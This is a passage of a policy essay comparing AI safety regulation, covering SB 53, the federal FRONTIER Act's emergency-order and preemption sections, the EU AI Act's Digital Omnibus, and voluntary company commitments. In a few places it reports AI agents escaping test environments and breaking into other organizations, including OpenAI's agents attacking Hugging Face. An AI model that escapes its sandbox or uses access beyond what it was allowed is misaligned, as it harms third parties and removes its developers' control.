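| Independent audits | None | None | Annual | Every six months | Annual; the largest developers also get a licensed review at least every six months |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $3m for repeat violations | $3m for repeat violations | $1m per violation per day | $1m per violation per day |
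| Who can set minimum standards for safety plans | Nobody | A state agency has some rulemaking power | Nobody explicitly | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |

The bill would also close the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face hack exposed. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. If an agent escaped its test environment and attacked another company, its developer would plausibly have to report it to Washington within three days.

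Section 8 goes much further than any disclosure law. If the secretary of commerce decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding. A company that disobeys can owe $10 million per violation per day, and a person who willfully disobeys can go to prison for up to ten years. This power is more than a modest win, and it is close to the strict rule that companies said SB 53 would lead to.

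Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would also protect companies. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock writes that the company got no due process. Under the Act, a company would get a hearing, and the government would have to justify its order. A developer might reasonably prefer a strict law with a set procedure to improvised orders from the president.

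In exchange, Section 9(b) sets a ceiling on state rules by banning "new substantive obligations." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force. States could still protect children, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

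This ceiling is narrower in subject than the June one but lasts longer, because Section 9 has no end date. News reports and politicians still kept saying the new bill had the three-year limit. On December 1, Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, criticized the new bill's supposed three-year provision and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

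Other parts of the text should also worry a state official. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal safety plans, but Section 9 has no start date of its own, so the bar on state rules would apparently begin at once. A company could then drop its California plan up to a year before it had to publish a federal one. The bar also covers developers of any AI model, including companies too small to have duties under the bill. And the official who runs the program may raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, as the Reason Foundation expects, only Congress could bring those models back under the law.

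### Normalization or counter-mobilization

Supporters of the inoculation view can count the FRONTIER Act as a success for modest rules. One state put into law what the leading companies already did, two other states copied and extended it, and within a year a Republican who had wanted to wipe out state AI laws was sponsoring audits, minimum standards and emergency orders. The measures that opponents had attacked in 2025 as the start of a slippery slope were now the uncontroversial part of the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits.

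Someone who holds the lightning-rod view can tell the same story by stressing that Obernolte wanted preemption before there was anything in SB 53 to preempt, and added safety duties when he could not get preemption without them. Section 9(b) would void every frontier safety law that advocates have won in the states and stop them from winning more. The state laws made the clause worth having, and the sponsors name them as its target in their summary.

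The text of the FRONTIER Act, at least as introduced, favors the inoculation reading. The bill is stricter than SB 53 on almost every duty they share and has stricter audit requirements than Illinois's law, whereas a weak federal standard that voided strict state rules would plainly be counter-mobilization. The exceptions are small. The bill has no whistleblower section, but state whistleblower laws would probably survive because Section 9 does not mention them.

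Even a strict law depends on enforcement, however, and Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been skeptical about AI safety. If Commerce issued lax standards and never used its emergency power, states could not fill the gap with their own rules. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive incident reports and sue over violations, but they could enforce only Commerce's standards.

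ARI explained in late 2025 why this matters even if the federal text copies a good state law. It called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It objected that no one systematically checks whether companies keep their promises, and that the promises do not have to be adequate, so a company could publish a plan to do essentially nothing. (Bullock gives a milder real example, a bare-bones plan from xAI that apparently complies.) ARI added that SB 53 gives no agency the power to update what it covers and nobody the power to act in an emergency. Even if a company identified a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it had already released, SB 53 would not require it to reduce the risk.

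The updating argument is the strongest of the four because it explains how the same text can be progress as a state law and a setback as a federal one. California passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can amend SB 53 when it goes out of date or pass a better law the next year. Congress may take years to fix a law that everyone agrees is broken, so a mild federal ceiling could block improvement for a decade.

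The FRONTIER Act addresses most of ARI's complaints. It has audits, minimum standards and emergency orders, and Commerce must review its requirements for safety plans every year. The main exception is that its thresholds can only go up. ARI had attacked the June draft even though it also had audits and standards. Carson called its preemption a "generational mistake" that made the federal standard a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum, and the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. In mid-2026, the loudest organized campaign against the federal bill came from people who wanted stricter rules.

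### From ceiling to floor

On November 19, 2026, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed to turn the ceiling in Section 9(b) into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. California might have a longer deadline for incident reports than the federal law but better whistleblower rules, and a court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single provisions.

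The change from a ceiling to a floor could show what the industry wants. Companies that supported the FRONTIER Act because they had come to accept audits and reporting should still support it, though less enthusiastically, while those that wanted to get rid of state laws should turn against it. There is already a hint from CCIA, whose chief economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on his own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, when it still had a ceiling.

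Fourteen months after CCIA asked Newsom to veto SB 53, its president, Matt Schruers, said at the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonized national approach. Keith reports that all the panelists, including Schruers, agreed that AI needs more oversight. This is a change in tone, but agreeing to more oversight commits CCIA to nothing until there is a bill, and a federal floor would not give Schruers a uniform standard because states could exceed it.

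Nothing had passed by then. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless the House and Senate acted by early January, the sponsors would have to start again in a House that Democrats controlled.

### The break-ins and the shocks before them

The July break-ins are the obvious alternative explanation for all this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found days later that its own agents were behind it. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during tests. But officials in Washington had already changed their minds about some of the risks in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April. According to Bullock, the White House had mostly tried to preempt state safety laws and then, within weeks,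 ordered a voluntary program for testing the most advanced models before release.

| Date | Step | Shocks that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | None |
| February 2026 | The White House opposes Utah's HB 286, which later dies | None |
| May 2026 | Illinois's legislature passes SB 315 | Mythos |
| June 4, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release their draft | Mythos |
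| July 23, 2026 | They introduce the FRONTIER Act | Mythos, the export controls on Fable 5, and the Hugging Face attack a week earlier |
| September 2026 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules, and California works on SB 813 and AB 1405 | All of these and Anthropic's disclosure |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan proposes a floor | All of these and the midterm elections |

The steps from September onward provide almost no evidence about SB 53. OpenAI was under investigation and under pressure because of its own agents' conduct when it asked for national rules. Trahan proposed the floor after an election that gave her party the House. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September also falls in this period.

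The FRONTIER Act is a closer case. The emergency orders in Section 8 probably weren't a response to the Hugging Face attack, although they look like one. The bill's text is stamped July 22, six days after the attack was disclosed, and drafters could not easily have written Section 8, which takes up about 17 of the bill's 74 pages, in less than a week. The Fable 5 episode in June is a more likely cause. It showed what happened when the government restricted a model without a law designed for the purpose, which Section 8 would forbid.

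The July break-ins can't explain the June draft or Illinois's law, which came before them, but Mythos might. Trahan wrote that she supported a federal bill because of Mythos's hacking abilities, and Illinois passed SB 315 about a month after Mythos was announced. But according to ARI, legislators from both parties in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills with third-party audits by late 2025, so the demand for audits existed before Mythos made it urgent.

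That leaves about six months, from Newsom's signing of SB 53 to April 2026, in which no shock had occurred. In that time New York enacted a weakened RAISE Act and Utah's bill failed, so there is little sign that SB 53 alone made stricter laws easier to pass. The comparison is a little unfair, because most state legislatures convene in January and pass bills in the spring, so few had time to act on SB 53 before Mythos arrived.

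SB 53's influence is clearest in the text of the later laws. Mythos can explain why Trahan wanted a federal bill, but not why the bill used California's computing threshold, nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the same duty to publish a safety framework. When politicians suddenly needed a law, they could copy one that was already in force and that companies had been subject to for months. If SB 53 had failed, they might have copied the stricter original RAISE Act, or started from nothing and taken longer.

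Utah may soon provide a cleaner test, because Fiefia plans to bring his frontier bill back in 2027. SB 53 was already law when the bill failed, so if much the same text passes a year later, something other than SB 53 will have made the difference. The most likely causes would be the shocks of 2026, a White House less willing to fight, or Fiefia's recent win over a sitting senator.

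## The EU AI Act: a broad law with a narrow part

In the American comparisons, a law's breadth is hard to separate from the politics of the state that considered it. The European Union's AI Act reduces that problem because it contains both broad and narrow rules. One part puts detailed duties on the many companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes, and another puts lighter duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models. The same legislators passed both parts together, and companies later tried to delay both.

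### Two sets of duties

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a longer set of "high-risk" uses, including sorting job applications, grading exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, and show that the system meets the rules before putting it on the market. Some of its customers must also assess how their use of the system affects people's rights. This part of the Act resembles Colorado's 2024 law, but it goes further and covers a market of about 450 million people.

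The duties for general-purpose models are lighter. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer must document its model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

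Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts drew up the code of practice for these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the duties.

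The model rules are narrow in coverage but stricter than California's SB 53. The Commission can demand access to a model and order its developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

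### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

Before the Act passed, some of the fiercest opposition was to its rules for AI models. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had none. The European Parliament added some in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. That November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules for models.

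The three governments lost on the main point when negotiators agreed in December 2023 to make the model duties binding. But the final Act does rely on a code and gave developers a year without penalties. EUbusiness reports that the duties applied from August 2, 2025, while the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026. Mistral and Aleph Alpha later signed the code. As in California, opponents won concessions before the rules passed, which may explain why they fought less hard afterwards.

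### Letters asking to "stop the clock"

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its requirements were to take effect in stages until August 2027. Each stage gave opponents a deadline to campaign against. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, the American venture-capital firm General Catalyst launched the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition with more than 60 European companies. Its stated purpose was to speed up the use of AI in European industry. Five months later, the coalition was organizing a campaign to delay the Act.

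On July 3, 2025, the coalition published an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties, due in August 2026, and the model duties, due the next month. Forty-six executives signed it, according to The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. The published list later grew to 58 names. Earlier that week, the heads of more than 30 start-ups had called the Act a "rushed ticking time bomb" and complained that its rules on general-purpose models were unclear, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). European companies therefore objected to the narrow part of the law as well as the broad part.

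ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reports that the Commission refused and said that the deadlines were legally binding. In June, however, the Commission had said that it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). It published the code, the compliance tool for the model rules, on July 10. That was ten weeks behind schedule by the dates in Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025), but three weeks before the model duties took effect. The standards for high-risk systems were still missing.

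### Who signed and who complained

The letter and the code had almost entirely different signatories. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only two of the 21, Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, also appear among the letter's 58 names.

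Most of the other signatories, such as Airbus, Carrefour, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, mainly use AI or build it into their products. The high-risk duties could cost them a lot, while the model duties cost them little and may even help, because a company that builds on someone else's model is entitled to documentation about it. The coalition recruited only European companies, though, so the absence of Google or OpenAI from the letter isn't evidence of what they wanted.

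Mistral's chief executive asked for a delay in July, and the company had signed the code by August 1. These positions are compatible, because signing was probably the easiest way to meet the duties once they were about to apply. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company likes the rules. The number of signatories has not grown. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 at the start, several more than the Commission listed a year later, and it is unclear why.

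Meta was the only large American developer to reject the whole code. It called the code too restrictive and said Europe was heading "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. Refusing a voluntary code is not by itself counter-mobilization, and Meta still has to obey the Act.

xAI's choice is more informative. It signed the safety and security chapter and refused the other two, and in a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code* it described requirements elsewhere in the Act and the code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions as an over-reach. Despite its poor record on safety testing, xAI objected least to the chapter that AI safety advocates care about most. Musk's own worries about AI risk may explain some of this, so other companies might not share xAI's preferences.

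### American pressure

The US government was attacking European digital rules at the same time. Vice President JD Vance criticized "excessive" regulation in February 2025, and the administration criticized the Commission's approval of the code in August. Later that month, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. He named digital taxes, digital services laws and digital markets laws, but not AI laws.

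This pressure may have made the Commission more willing to revise its digital laws. But if the pressure had shaped the revision of the AI Act, American model developers should have been among the main winners, and they got almost nothing.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, four months after refusing the pause, the European Commission proposed amending the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Borg Bugeja, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*, 2026).

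Parliament wanted fixed dates and resisted some of the proposed cuts. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* describes two of them. The Commission wanted to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and to stop requiring registration of systems on the high-risk list that claim an exemption because they pose little risk. The final text keeps both duties in a lighter form.

The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed version on June 16, 2026. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

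| Rule | Companies covered | Start date in the 2024 Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Many | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Many | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Staff understanding of AI | Every company that sells AI or uses it at work | February 2025 | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
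| Labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | Many | August 2026 | August 2026, with four extra months for existing systems to add machine-readable marks |
| General-purpose models | Dozens | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Same duties and dates |
| Tools that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Any company | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

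Besides changing the dates for the high-risk rules, the Omnibus weakened the rules themselves. It moved machinery from the Act's direct reach to a separate machinery law, which must include equivalent requirements by August 2028. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer products count as high-risk, and simplified the paperwork for medium-sized companies. The core requirements, such as risk management and data quality, stayed in place.

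Reopening the Act also worked against companies in some ways. The new ban followed a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced sexualized images of people on the social network X. The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect these companies' premises and impose daily penalties on them. Companies may welcome a single regulator in place of 27 national ones, but the change put more of the large American developers' business under the body that supervises their models.

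Legislators amended only one clause in the chapter on models. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Developers can still rely on the code to show compliance.

Some lobbyists had asked for much more. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a spring 2026 position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called for pausing the whole framework, including the model rules, until at least August 2028. It also asked for a clause requiring the AI Office to weigh competitiveness when enforcing the Act. The final text contains neither, but it does include an exception to the new ban for developers with effective safeguards, which the paper also requested.

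### Why the model rules survived

The different outcomes have an obvious explanation in breadth, and missing technical standards also explain a lot. Such standards tell a maker of hiring software, for example, how to show that its data are good enough. Europe's standards bodies were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. Legislators gave these delays as their reason for the new dates, and the Commission's conduct supports that explanation. It had refused an unconditional pause but said it was open to one if compliance tools were late, and its proposal tied the start of the duties to the standards. If it had only wanted to please companies, a plain delay would have been simpler.

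But missing standards cannot explain every change. A later deadline would have solved that problem without softening the staff duty or narrowing what counts as a safety component. Those changes respond to complaints about the burden on business. The law's breadth also partly caused the shortage. A law that covers exam grading, credit checks and surgical robots needs many standards, as well as authorities in 27 countries, while thirteen experts could write the code for models in under a year.

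The Commission reopened the Act because of worry about Europe's competitiveness. The AI amendments were part of a larger package to simplify EU digital law, and the executives' letter cited Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had warned that Europe was falling behind economically. But this worry doesn't explain why the model rules weren't relaxed, since relaxing them would have helped Mistral, the European company most often described as a rival to the American labs.

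A better explanation for that is who pays. Most of the companies with expensive duties under the model rules are American, and few European voters or employers gain if OpenAI has less to document. In 2023 the French and German governments were each defending a domestic start-up. By 2026 both start-ups had signed the code, and the Commission was pushing for Europe to depend less on foreign technology. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 also made a delay harder to justify. Asked afterwards whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

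The order of the deadlines may also have mattered, but it doesn't fit every outcome. The model duties had already applied for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and suspending them would have penalized the companies that had complied. However, legislators weakened the duty on staff understanding, which had applied since February 2025. The labeling duty had not started, but it took effect almost on schedule, and more than 180 organizations signed a separate code for it. The number of companies covered doesn't fit every outcome either. Compliance cost fits somewhat better, since labeling a chatbot is cheap and the high-risk duties are not, although the staff duty was cheap too.

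### The first information requests

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but this must be wrong, because Borak (2026) had reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

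Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The summary requirement had been law for a year by then. Some of these companies may not have been late, because the deadline for models released before August 2025 is August 2027. Still, the number suggests that many companies had done little about the rules while nobody could enforce them.

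This weakens the evidence from the quiet first year. A company has little reason to campaign against a duty it can ignore without penalty. Mätzler calls the earlier supervision "very cooperative", and the European Commission said that informal talks would remain its first choice after August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's early decisions will determine whether developers take the code seriously. An information request comes before any formal case, so by December 2026 the companies had not yet faced fines. If the office fines a company, that company may start to lobby against rules it had tolerated.

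### What the case gives each view

The broad part of the Act gives the lightning-rod view some support. Opponents could ask to "stop the clock" only because the Act set dates for its rules to take effect, and within sixteen months of its entry into force the Commission had proposed to amend it. But the opponents won a delay rather than a repeal, and reopening the Act also led to a new ban and a stronger AI Office. The 2023 fight over the model rules also took place before the Act became law, so it was not a reaction to an existing law.

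The model rules support the inoculation view. Most of the large American developers signed the code, and legislators kept the duties in place despite requests to suspend them. Legislators also gave the AI Office more power over the same companies' products, which is some evidence that a first rule can make the next one easier. But acceptance of the model rules did nothing to protect the high-risk rules. The model rules also had the advantage of burdening mostly foreign firms, whereas SB 53's costs fall on California's own companies.

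The stakes view correctly predicts that pressure would grow with worry about Europe's economy, whatever the details of the Act. It has more trouble explaining which parts of the Act were targeted, since the model developers had the most money at stake and received the least relief. A defender could reply that the developers' money has less influence in Brussels than in Washington or Sacramento, which, in the earlier model, would lower a campaign's chance of success.

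This is weak evidence about modest rules, because the European model rules became law as one chapter of a much larger act. We don't know whether they could have won a majority or withstood a campaign by themselves. The rest of the act may even have protected them, since legislators under pressure to help business could delay the high-risk duties, which mattered most to European employers, and leave the model chapter nearly untouched. SB 53 is not part of a larger act, so California legislators have no broader duties to give up in its place.

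## Voluntary commitments and the 2023 US executive order

Voluntary commitments give opponents even less to attack than SB 53 does. Opponents have no statute to repeal or challenge in court, and a company that regrets its commitment can usually drop it. In July 2023 the Biden administration collected voluntary commitments from AI companies, and in October Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Republicans campaigned on repealing the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office but left the commitments alone.

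### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognize AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society such as bias, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

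The first version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a new model only as capable as GPT-4 was exempt. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, so at least on paper the commitments were a stopgap.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all sixteen signatories had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13 percent.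 Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure what a company disclosed, which may differ from what it did. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could guard its weights carefully, say nothing about it, and score zero. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights makes little sense for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their strongest criticism is that the White House created no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept them or changed anything because of them. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading labs, and they may have been doing much of this already.

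No organized campaign seems to have formed against the commitments. The closest thing to one was criticism of a document derived from them, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus 2025) cites Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying that the G7 countries built the code "heavily upon" the White House commitments. The code touched on misinformation, diversity and climate change. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan criticized vague codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas". The companies' original promises drew no such complaint, although one promise mentioned bias and discrimination.

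### Promises that lapsed

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Signatories agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The original sixteen agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025, so eight of the twenty eventual signatories had published nothing ten months after the summit.

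A company can also withdraw a promise it has published. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main voluntary safety document since 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

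SB 53, in force for less than two months, did not prevent this. Anthropic kept the policy separate from the framework it published to comply with the law, and even for a change to that framework, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish and justify it. The policy change was at least public, and Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, ran the headline "The end of voluntary pauses".

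The new condition suggests that competition was the problem, which is the reason Anthropic originally gave for wanting a law. Opponents don't have to lobby against a company's promise to pause, because the company has its own reasons to drop it.

Other promises expired, including an accord to limit AI's risks to elections that leading AI companies signed at the 2024 Munich Security Conference. Kraus notes that it lapsed at the end of that year and that the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it.

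Some of the promises became law. Four of the eight White House commitments, on red-teaming, sharing information with the government, protecting weights and public reporting, have rough counterparts in SB 53. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is even closer to the law's main requirement. SB 53 left out the hardest part of the Seoul text, the promise not to build a model whose risks the company cannot contain. A company may include that promise in its framework, but the law doesn't require it.

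### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, covered discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI, as well as the largest models. For those models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-teaming. The order gave the government no power to stop a release, so its reporting requirement fits the definition of a modest win.

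The reporting requirement also placed very little burden on companies while it lasted. In Epoch AI's estimates, no model was trained with more than 10^26 operations until Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Companies planning such a model also had to report, but the Commerce Department never finalized the rule it proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly.

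Opponents still made the order a national target. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal it, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Most criticism of the order fell under those two complaints. The platform didn't mention the reporting duty, which some conservatives attacked mainly because they thought a law meant for national emergencies gave Biden no authority to demand reports about ordinary commercial software.

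Later Republican criticism had the same targets. Kraus writes that some Republicans suspect that the phrase "AI safety" is a cover for progressive social causes. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship about race and gender. The AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the Commerce Department's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, but did not propose abolishing the guide. Cruz's accusation and the Action Plan both came after the revocation, so they show what critics disliked but not why Trump revoked the order.

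Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the order was in peril because safety advocates had failed to insulate it from partisan politics. The danger was already clear, since Trump had won the election a month earlier on a platform that promised repeal. Leicht's explanation is plausible, because the order combined a reporting duty that few voters had heard of with provisions on discrimination that Republicans were eager to attack, and Trump could revoke both with one signature.

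The revocation is weaker evidence of opposition to the reporting duty than it seems. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in a single action that rescinded 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. An order containing only the reporting duty might have been on the same list, but it probably would not have been in the Republican platform, and its repeal would have been a much smaller event.

Comparing the order with the White House commitments helps to separate these explanations. The same administration produced both within a few months, and both mentioned discrimination. If the subject alone had provoked Republicans, they should have attacked the commitments too. They attacked only the order, which was binding and had Biden's signature on it, and this is some of the better evidence for the lightning-rod view in the American record. Another explanation is that a president cannot cancel companies'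 promises, so candidates gain nothing by promising to do it. That is still a version of the lightning-rod view, since it means that opponents need something they can repeal.

### What was left after the revocation

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration launched in November 2023 to test advanced models, outlasted the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", as Kraus reports. It still tests models with the companies' consent. Britain had renamed its institute earlier that year, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech.

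Leicht had argued that the institutes were the main success of the first two years of AI safety policy. Regulation draws organized opposition from the industries it affects, he wrote, while a new testing body meets much less resistance. He thought the American institute was more exposed than others because it came out of a more contentious policy. It still survived, with a new name and mission, but the order's reporting duty did not. This favors the mildest kind of measure, though the institute now works to protect American companies from foreign regulation and is no longer quite what safety advocates wanted.

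The order's computing threshold of 10^26 operations also survived. SB 1047 and then SB 53 used it, and so does the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican is sponsoring. Few Republicans seem to object to the number now that it has no connection to Biden.

The federal government later returned to some of the 2023 order's aims. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order Trump signed in June 2026, apparently in response to the hacking abilities of new models. The order set up a voluntary program for the government to examine advanced models before their release, seventeen months after Trump revoked a requirement that developers report on such models.

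### Can a pledge prevent a law?

A voluntary pledge could also affect policy by satisfying the people who would otherwise demand a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

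In an example from Malhotra (2019), participants first rated their support for strict regulations, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then read about pledges companies might make to regulate themselves, some "deep", such as making containers from 70 percent recycled material, and others "shallow", such as using 30 percent. Either all the companies in the industry took part or only half did. Participants then rated the strict regulations again, and the study treated any drop in support as the effect of the pledge.

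The researchers used simulations to turn these changes in attitude into political outcomes.

| Companies' pledge | Simulated cases in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Shallow, by the whole industry | 16% |
| Deep, by the whole industry | 4% |

A weak pledge by the whole industry cut the supporters' advantage by 52 percentage points, and a much stronger pledge cut it by only another 12. Pledges that only half the companies joined seem to have made little difference, though Malhotra's sentence about them is garbled. The full article similarly reports that modest pledges discouraged all three groups, most strongly when every company joined. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may work.

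These effects are large but could be smaller outside the experiment. Participants answered the same question twice within minutes, and some may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers expected it. They also had no reason to doubt that the companies would keep their word, whereas a real pledge may come with a record like the one Wang and colleagues compiled. Finally, using more recycled plastic reduces waste in proportion, but a person worried that AI could help someone make a biological weapon may not feel reassured when companies promise to test for it.

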